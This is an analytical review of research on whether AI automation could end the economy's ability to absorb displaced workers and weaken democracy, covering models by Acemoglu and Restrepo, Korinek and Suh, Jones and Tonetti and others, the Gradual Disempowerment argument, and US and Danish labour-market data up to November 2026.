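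The timing of democracy's spread supports part of this view. In 2014 the political scientist Seva Gunitsky linked waves of democracy and dictatorship to sudden shifts in power among the leading states. Democracies multiplied after the Allied victory in 1918, after 1945 and after the Soviet collapse. Fascism spread in the 1930s, while the Depression damaged the democracies and Germany recovered. Countries copied the winners, and the winners also occupied some countries and pressured others.

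But victory was not entirely an accident. The United States could supply its allies because it had a huge industrial economy, and its wealth and its democracy may have supported each other. American backing did not always help democracy, though. The United States supported coups against elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The democracies it installed by force lasted in Germany and Japan but failed in Afghanistan. Treisman's account fits these three cases, because defeat gave each country a new government, but only Germany and Japan had the industry and schooling to sustain a democracy.

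Others credit ideas. John Mueller argued in 1999 that democracy spread much as other ideas do, through persuasion and imitation, and that a country need not be rich to adopt it. India is strong evidence for his view. It was very poor when it held its first general election in 1951–52, and it returned to elections even after Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties from 1975 to 1977. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war or any great demand for their work in factories. But democratic ideas were also popular in 1919, and most of the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe still failed.

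If democracy spread and lasted mainly because of power or ideas, automation would matter less than Dafoe fears. Citizens who lost their jobs could keep the vote because people believed they should have it, or because the strongest country insisted on it. AI would threaten democracy in other ways, such as by helping a dictatorship overtake the United States or by making propaganda more persuasive. Since most rich democracies were also American allies, it is hard to tell from the historical record which cause mattered most.

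### Von Knebel's review

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed studies of democracy and asked which of its causes automation would weaken. He separated three causes of its rise from three advantages that helped it survive.

| Cause or advantage | Helped democracy to | Von Knebel's view of automation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with rising equality | Rise | Growth continues, but inequality may increase |
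| Need for soldiers, and fear of revolt | Rise | Weaker |
| Need for educated workers | Rise | Probably weaker, though he is unsure |
| Growth and innovation | Survive | Democracies may lose any lead they have |
| Success in war | Survive | Weaker |
| Better use of information | Survive | Most likely to disappear |

He put information last because the Soviet Union struggled to plan its economy centrally, and AI might let a dictatorship process far more data. He thought rising inequality was the most direct way democracy could end, because owners would have more to lose from elections and would need voters less.

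Separating the rise of democracy from its survival is useful, and few writers on AI do it. But von Knebel's method makes his conclusion look more general than it is. He does not list his search terms or say how he chose studies, so another researcher could not repeat the review. He also says that he emphasised causes that automation was likely to affect, so his review would naturally find that most of them are exposed.

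He largely leaves out democratic neighbours and past experience of political competition, partly because governments can't easily change them, but they may still explain why democracies last. He also doesn't weigh American power as a separate cause. He covers only transitions that rulers led or helped, so he says little about countries where protesters or strikers forced a change. He discounts fear of revolt mainly because countries where many civilians own guns are no more democratic than others, but strikes and mass protests can also threaten a ruler.

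The evidence for von Knebel's six causes also varies greatly. Scholars still dispute whether democracies innovate more, and democracies may win wars partly because they choose easier ones. If those advantages were never large, losing them would do democracy little harm. Von Knebel warns that democracy is too recent to provide much data.

His most useful evidence on the survival of rich democracies comes from a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that wealthier democracies were less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but that wealth did not protect them once the slide had begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started sliding avoided a breakdown. A planner who relies on her country's wealth should therefore watch for early signs of a slide, such as a government taking control of the courts or the election authority, and not wait until an election is cancelled.

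## Formal models of economies and states that no longer need human labour

No country has ever run without human labour, so historians can't tell a planner what would happen to wages or votes in one. Economists instead build models of such an economy by writing down assumptions about how it works and calculating what follows from them. A planner can use a model to find out which assumption a hopeful or alarming forecast depends on, but not whether that assumption is true.

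### Tasks, displacement and new tasks

In 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published the model of automation that most later work builds on. They describe production as a list of tasks, such as cutting cloth or checking an invoice. People can do every task, machines can do some, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper.

In a simple task-based model, firms spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the labour share falls to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Wages may still rise, because cheaper production increases output, but output must grow by more than 20% for half of the new total to exceed 60% of the old one. If it grows by less, wages fall. They call technologies "so-so" if they displace people but save firms little money, such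 as self-checkout tills.

People can also invent new tasks. If ten new tasks that people do best replace ten old ones that machines did, the labour share returns to 60%. This is the reinstatement effect, which models the kind of new work that Autor and colleagues counted.

In the model, new tasks can keep pace with automation because displacing workers makes labour cheaper relative to capital, so inventors gain less from automating another task and more from finding new uses for people. The two kinds of invention can then balance indefinitely, which would explain why the economy has kept absorbing displaced workers for two centuries. But Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that if machines become cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything. In 2019 they estimated that, in the United States, the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement through new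 tasks roughly cancelled out from 1947 to 1987. Over the next thirty years, displacement was about twice as strong as reinstatement.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose a meal requires 100 equal tasks. A hundred workers do one task each and make 100 meals a day, so each can earn one meal a day. Then someone invents free machines that do 95 of the tasks. The workers move to the last five, with 20 people on each. They now make 2,000 meals a day and can earn 20 each.

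| Tasks that machines do | Workers on each remaining task | Daily wage in meals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | none needed | no more than the machine's price |

Now suppose a firm can rent a machine that does a worker's share of the last five of 100 tasks for half a meal a day. No employer will pay a worker more than that, so the wage falls from 20 meals to half a meal at most, even though the workers are as skilled as before. An economist who had watched the first 95 tasks being automated would have seen wages rise by more each time. Like Russell's chicken, she would have been most confident that the pattern would continue just before it ended.

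### Machines that cost something

The wage keeps rising up to the last five tasks partly because the model assumes that machines are free. Korinek and Suh dropped that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. They ranked tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumed that machines take over the tasks in that order, starting with those that need the least.

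If the number of machines is fixed, wages can collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85%. By the time machines can do ten of every eleven tasks, there are more than enough workers for the rest. The surplus workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, for what it would cost to use a machine instead, which lowers everyone's wage.

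Building more machines pushes wages back up, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They derived a formula for wage growth when some human tasks always remain. With the values they used in their simulations, it gives these results:

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
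|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | none, and the wage falls to what a machine earns |

In this model, faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9% a year and hurts them above that rate, because the economy can't add machines faster than 18% a year. The 1% row is Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario and resembles the past century. A planner who concluded from that century that automation raises wages would be right at rates up to 9% but could be badly wrong at higher ones.

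They also simulated what happens when no human tasks remain. If machines take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. Output then grows by 18% a year, and the labour share shrinks towards zero because the number of machines grows while the number of people doesn't. In a fourth simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

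These results depend on whether there is a hardest thing that people can do. Korinek and Suh argue that there may be one, because the brain's computing power is finite. They also doubt that new kinds of work would help workers. They see new jobs as fresh combinations of old mental steps, so a machine that can do all the steps can do the new jobs too. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting, reading and judging, all of which people did before chatbots existed.

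Scarce land or minerals would make things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such a resource accounted for 10% of national income, wages peaked after about 10 years even in their business-as-usual scenario, and by year 25 had fallen to the cost of having a machine do the same work. But a society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

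### What a worker saves in computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about wages from similar premises. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumed that computers will eventually be able to do any work at some finite cost, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He distinguished bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. In his model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

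In an economy that no longer needs human labour, a worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace her. Wages also stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion people have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all existing computers. The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, computers would match humanity's total around 2050 to 2060, and from then on labour could receive at most half of income. Capacity may well grow faster, and better software would let each computer replace more people.

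Restrepo proved that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing everything the old way. But some individuals could still lose heavily. Restrepo expects sudden drops in pay if automation is limited by a lack of know-how, because a single breakthrough could automate the last task that only a particular group of workers could do. He expects a gradual change if the limit is computing power.

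In Korinek and Suh's model, workers end up worse off than today. With the values in their simulations, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50. Workers in Restrepo's model avoid this loss because they could rebuild the old economy with their labour alone. In Korinek and Suh's model they would also need machines, which they could not afford because machines cost about three times as much to rent once they can do everything. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production depends on other scarce resources. Real workers do need land, energy and equipment, so his reassurance about wages is less secure than his prediction about the labour share.

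### Weak links

Both of these models allow AI to transform the economy within decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a much slower change because the tasks that machines can't do, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, and any value below one makes every task essential.

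Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate relies on dates of automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". With an elasticity of 0.1, the estimate falls to 57%, their lowest.

They then supposed that AI did the cognitive half of all paid work with infinite productivity. Output would rise by only 18%, because everything else would stay the same. But this calculation also leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, still far short of explosive growth.

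In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of a future that resembles the past, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine in the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth would approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite just before 2060, provided machines could take over the last tasks.

The outcome for workers depends on those last tasks. If machines eventually do them all, the labour share falls to zero. If people always do 3% of tasks, the labour share rises towards 100%, because machines make everything else almost free. If the human part keeps shrinking but never disappears, the share stays a little under two-thirds. Jones and Tonetti modelled all three cases because they could not determine from historical data which was right. In the simulation that resembles the past, economic growth is indistinguishable across the three for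 the next 75 years, so a planner could not use growth figures up to 2100 to identify the right one.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti expect automation too late, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations extrapolate from earlier machines without using data on AI, so they could well be too slow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones added that weak links may speed up the harm from AI while delaying its benefits, since an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system.

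### Who owns the machines

If the labour share falls to zero, people's incomes will depend on what they own. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich tend to pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 77 studies which found that American firms can't easily replace labour with capital. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, agrees that most estimates point that way. But those studies measured capital that needs workers, such as hammers and lathes, and robots that run themselves would stay useful however many there were.

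Trammell and Patel illustrate the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone lived off their present wealth, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. The highest Gini coefficient ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the real outcome to be even more unequal, because 42% of Americans own no shares and a cheap house would earn little in an automated economy. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines. They do not forecast when this will happen.

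### Why elites concede the vote

A majority that owned nothing could still tax the owners if it kept the vote. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson give the best-known formal account of why rulers share power, most fully in a 2006 book. In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that occasionally gets a chance to revolt, perhaps during a depression. The majority gains from a revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of the economy that the fighting would destroy. If the elite takes half of all income and a revolt would destroy 30%, the majority would end up with 70% of the old total instead of 50%.

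The elite could promise to share its income, but like a wartime promise to conscripts, that promise could be broken once the crisis passes. It could also use force, or give the majority the vote, which lets poorer people set taxes after the crisis as well. The elite extends the vote when it would lose less by doing so than through repression or revolt.

AI could change each of these costs. The figures below are invented and show what each course would cost the elite, as a percentage of its income.

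| Situation | Give the vote | Repress | Risk a revolt | Cheapest for the elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial economy | 30 | 40 | 60 | Give the vote |
| AI makes policing cheap | 30 | 10 | 60 | Repress |
| Voters without jobs demand higher taxes | 70 | 40 | 60 | Repress |
| AI makes a revolt almost hopeless | 30 | 40 | 5 | Ignore the threat |
| AI makes policing cheap, but growth makes it cheaper still to support everyone | 5 | 10 | 60 | Give the vote |

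The elite's choice in the last row would change again if repression cost 2 instead of 10, so the model doesn't support a general conclusion about AI. A planner would have to know which cost will fall furthest.

In a country that is already a democracy, the rich or the army may take the vote back. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they do so when they would lose less from a coup than they would save in taxes. A coup in an industrial economy can set off strikes that stop the factories, but automated factories would keep running, so they would lose less. However, if Treisman is right that rulers often introduced democracy by mistake, the model describes only some of the transitions it was built to explain.

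### Democracy between two economies

Ben Garfinkel expects democracy to recede partly because it has been rare for most of history. He also argues for this using Acemoglu and Robinson's framework. Before industrialisation, the rich owned land, which the poor could seize and divide without ruining it. A factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also benefited from tax-funded schools. Workers became more dangerous to ignore because they lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could halt long supply chains. These changes made it safer for the rich to give people the vote and riskier to refuse.

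Garfinkel thinks full automation would undo most of the conditions that favour democracy. Workers could no longer strike, rulers would need no conscripts, and machines could put down protests. Most people would live on welfare payments, and taking wealth from its owners would do less economic damage, so voters might demand more redistribution. He describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation where conditions suit democracy unusually well. He also warns against trusting any theory of why democracy spread too much, because such theories are hard to confirm. He says this theory neglects culture.

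The argument depends on elites and citizens having opposed interests. Trammell and Patel also start from the fact that automation makes redistribution less disruptive, but they count it in democracy's favour, because while voters hold power they can tax the rich without discouraging anyone from working. Garfinkel considered what owners would do once they expected those taxes. They disagree about who holds power when automation arrives, which economics alone cannot settle.

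### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, people would lose both kinds of influence.

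Kulveit and colleagues identify three ways the state depends on its citizens. It needs their taxes, so it has reason to keep them productive. It needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. It also needs people to write, interpret and enforce its laws, and they use their judgement in doing so. AI could replace citizens in all three roles. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states funded by oil.

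Kulveit and colleagues argue that one remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. They expect similar problems elsewhere, because a company that gains money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more.

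Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less, from an extreme one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy. Their paper contains no formal model or estimate of how fast this would happen, and it shows how people could lose influence without showing that they would. They admit that their argument needs ways to measure human influence, and propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

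Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in a 2025 series of essays on what they call the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of oil states. They mainly worry that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in people. In their account, the AI's owners may keep control and neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose control, because competition would push them to hand decisions to machines that decide faster.

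### Replies

The most direct reply is that people own the AI, so its profits will go to them. Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, in an August 2025 interview. Duvenaud compared human owners to the English aristocracy before the industrial revolution, who held the land and the political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. He accepted that he could not rule out people collecting a small share for ever. His example is less alarming than he suggests, because the aristocracy stayed rich for generations and the House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911. A decline that slow would give owners time to respond, though AI may bring change faster than the industrial revolution did.

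Spreading ownership would help more people than relying on today's owners. If AI made output per person ten times as large, a government could give everyone today's average income by taking a tenth of output and sharing it equally. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, but point out that capital would be harder to tax than ever, because robot factories could operate anywhere. An investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to hold twice as much there as in a high-tax one if capital earned 5% a year, but only a year if it earned 100%. They conclude that such a tax would need international agreement, which they consider unlikely but not hopeless.

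Trammell and Patel also deny that people need economic value to have political power. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that a society could deliberately spread enough of this power to give everyone a say. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. But even democratic governments have good reason to stop their citizens from acquiring dangerous weapons, so this is a weak basis for the vote.

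Institutions may also outlast the conditions that produced them, as British suffrage outlasted conscription, though the state still needed workers and taxpayers. Acemoglu and Robinson's model depends on similar persistence, since the majority accepts the vote instead of a promise only because the vote will be harder for the elite to take back once the danger of revolt has passed. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes courts, parties and civic groups as a protective belt around democracy, but doubts that they would work the same way if citizens lost their economic leverage. That doubt is fair, though courts would not stop functioning as soon as unemployment rose. The models leave open how long institutions would last without that leverage, which matters a great deal to planners.

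AI could also make citizens more powerful. Duvenaud expects politicians with AI advisers to represent voters better, at least in the short run. He also expects people without jobs to have plenty of time to protest and AI to help them organise. But he thinks this would provoke governments into restricting their freedom, since a state might not survive if a third of its people could spend every day blocking roads. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, better-organised protesters would raise the cost of repression while automated police would lower it, and the model does not determine which effect would be larger.

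## Labour-market data since the arrival of generative AI

Economists need data on jobs and pay, not just models, to tell whether the real economy has started towards full automation. The relevant data begin in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI into ordinary use. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, against 3.6% four years earlier, so labour absorption has not visibly failed for workers as a whole. The evidence of trouble mostly concerns young people looking for their first office job.

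### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, first published in August 2025 and since updated, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of these firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development is in the most exposed group and cleaning in the least exposed.

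Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. In July 2025 it was 15% lower. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

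Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The opposite happened when AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, as women already working as operators lost their jobs while newcomers found other openings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to the model and was flat or rising where they mostly worked with it. Base pay changed little, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares.

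Losses in jobs exposed to AI cut total employment in this age group by about 6 percentage points. Growth in less exposed jobs offset about 4 of those points, so the total fell by about 2%. Some of that growth would have happened without AI. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

### What else could explain the gap

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Either could have reduced graduate hiring even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between them.

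| Adjustment | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the employment gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, because they affected construction most, and construction has little exposure to AI. Over-hiring explains part of the gap. Relative to other jobs, employment in exposed jobs rose 13 points early in the pandemic, was back to its earlier level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points. A return to normal can't explain that last fall. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

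Outsourcing is harder to rule out. Firms can most easily send abroad the jobs that people can do from home, but the gap also appears among bank tellers and receptionists, who can't work remotely. However, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI.

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. This may be because graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, which would make employers wary of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are also best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect.

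The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points at the ADP firms but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services but different ones for education, health and government. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so young people may have gone to employers outside the sample. A planner can rely on the direction of this result for office work, but not on the 19% for the whole country.

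### Denmark's records

Denmark's government keeps records of everyone's pay and hours, which let researchers test the effect of chatbots on actual users. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard used two surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They linked the answers to the official records and compared changes in pay and hours between people who took up chatbots and people who did not. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates, cancels out.

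*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and a later summary of the paper rules out changes larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs and among the heaviest users. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reported that most employers in the occupations studied had nevertheless adopted chatbots, and that new tasks such as overseeing AI output had become common. Workers who used chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to change average earnings.

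The comparison would miss a change that affected users and non-users alike. If employers across an industry put off hiring juniors to see what AI could do, workplaces with and without chatbots would both have fewer juniors. The result also mostly concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which answered questions but rarely carried out long tasks alone. American survey data for 2022 to 2024 show hardly any gap either, so the two countries may differ less than the headline results suggest.

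*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations that use AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest among the lowest-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortage of 2021 and 2022, so some of it could be a return to normal.

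### Comparing AI with computers and the internet

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, asked whether jobs were changing faster than after earlier technologies arrived. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) dates their study to October 2025. They measured how far the mix of occupations had moved from its starting point, which economists usually calculate as

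D = ½ × Σ |share of workers in each occupation now − share at the start|

If office jobs fall from 50% to 45% of employment and care jobs rise from 20% to 25%, D is 5%, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet. But the change had sped up before the release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers' own account. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

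This result is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs make up less than 6% of ADP's sample, so an 11% fall among them removes about 0.6% of all jobs, too few to show up clearly in D. The researchers accept that they might miss a small, early disruption but would notice a large one. They would also miss a slowdown in hiring that affected every occupation equally, because the mix of occupations would stay the same.

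The comparison with computers offers limited reassurance, because computers took decades to change work. In its first three years, a technology that eventually replaced most workers could look much like one that didn't. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* provides good evidence that no sudden collapse had happened by August 2025, but weak evidence about what will happen by 2035.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

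In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The trend would have produced about 33.4 million such jobs, but the researchers found about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

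The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may account for some of the gap. Its size also depends on the trend line. If white-collar employment had been on course to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, there would be no gap. The fall since April 2023 does not depend on a trend line, but it is measured from near the peak of the hiring boom. RAISE US also has some stake in how people see the problem. It began with more than $500 million, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

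Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies themselves blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 208,000 of these from May 2023 to October 2026, and 319,000 more construction jobs than usual from building data centres. The layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people a month in total. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives a figure of only 1,200 for October.

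Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. They may also keep quiet about AI's role in other cuts to avoid bad publicity. The count also excludes reduced hiring, where the payroll study found most of the effect. Some of the construction jobs will disappear once builders finish the data centres, and these jobs would not help much if a graduate wanted to work in marketing.

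A Goldman analysis covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* found that people who lose jobs in exposed occupations take about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst. Older displaced workers also fared badly after earlier waves of automation. It may therefore be harder for young people to enter exposed jobs and for older people to return to them.

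The official figures for November 2026 are weak but ambiguous. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its estimates for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0% only because the labour force shrank by 178,000 (Inquisitr, *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026).

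The loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs in November is well within the margin of error for a monthly change, which is more than 100,000, so it deserves little weight by itself. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Hiring was flat in every major industry, which fits a general slowdown better than one caused by AI, because AI should affect office work more than restaurants or construction.

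### How fast firms are adopting AI

Economists who expect the economy to keep absorbing displaced workers often point out that new technologies spread slowly. AI has spread faster than electricity or computers did, at least by the simplest measures.

| Technology | Starting point | Spread in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | First public power stations, 1882 | Under 5% of factory power in 1899, about half around 1919 |
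| Computers at work | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | About 25% of workers in 1984 and 47% in 1993 |
| Generative AI, workers | ChatGPT, 2022 | Nearly half of workers by 2025 |
| AI, firms | ChatGPT, 2022 | 25% of firms in late 2026 |

The factory figures come from the economic historian Paul David and the computer figures from government surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the estimate for workers, and CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Goldman's tracker, gives the estimate for firms. Computers took about twelve years to reach the share of workers that generative AI reached in about three. But the figures count different levels of commitment, since asking a chatbot to tidy up an email is enough to count as a user, while a factory owner had to buy a motor.

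David argued in 1990 that electricity raised productivity substantially only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around it. At first, many had simply replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts. Firms using AI face similar delays. Privacy rules, legal liability and poor data have slowed adoption in law, finance and medicine, while programmers could start using AI at once. The Yale study predicts larger effects when firms rebuild whole workflows. It reports that 77% of the tasks that business customers gave Claude through its programming interface were automation, compared with about half in the chatbot.

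In software, where people use AI most, much of the gain from AI can be lost before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use it, and these steps limit output as the weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model. That is good for the people who do them, at least until AI can do them too. The flat downloads are less encouraging, because cheaper cloth created jobs only when people wanted much more of it, and programmers can't count on the same effect if people don't want much more software. But a new program can take years to gain users, so early download figures may understate demand.

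### What would count as a break

A planner needs to decide in advance what evidence would convince her that the economy had failed to absorb displaced workers, or she will be able to explain away almost any figure. The unemployment rate is a poor test because it excludes people who have given up looking for work, as people did in November. Wages are also a poor test because in some models of automation they keep rising until shortly before they collapse.

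The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better measure than the share of all adults who do, because schooling and ageing affect it less. In the United States, it fell by about 5 percentage points after 2007 and took until 2019 to recover, so even a deep fall has a precedent if it follows a recession. In the recoveries after 2001 and 2009, it fell by only about one more point while output was growing, and it stopped falling within about two years. A fall of 3 points over five years or less, while output per person keeps rising, would be outside the range observed in the post-war United States.

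Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If two in five of them never found other work, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job, now about 80%, would fall by about 3 points. If this took three years, the planner would see the drop by about 2030. If it took fifteen, the rate would fall by only 0.2 points a year, less than in many ordinary slowdowns, and she would need other evidence.

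| Series | Signs of a break | Earliest useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in work | Falls 3 points within five years while output per person grows | About three years |
| All workers in the most exposed occupations | Falls more than 2.5% a year, faster than retirement alone would cause, for three years | About three years |
| People who were 22 to 25 in 2026 | At 27 to 30, their share in work is 3 points below that of earlier cohorts | 2031 |
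| Labour share | Falls more than 6 points within five years | About five years |

These thresholds are judgements based on the past record. The labour share needs a high threshold because it fell by about 6 points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before generative AI existed. Employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing, by about 4% in total at ADP's firms since 2022, so it is far from its threshold. The young workers' series tests whether today's gap is temporary or lasting, because people who missed an office job at 23 may have found a good one by 29.

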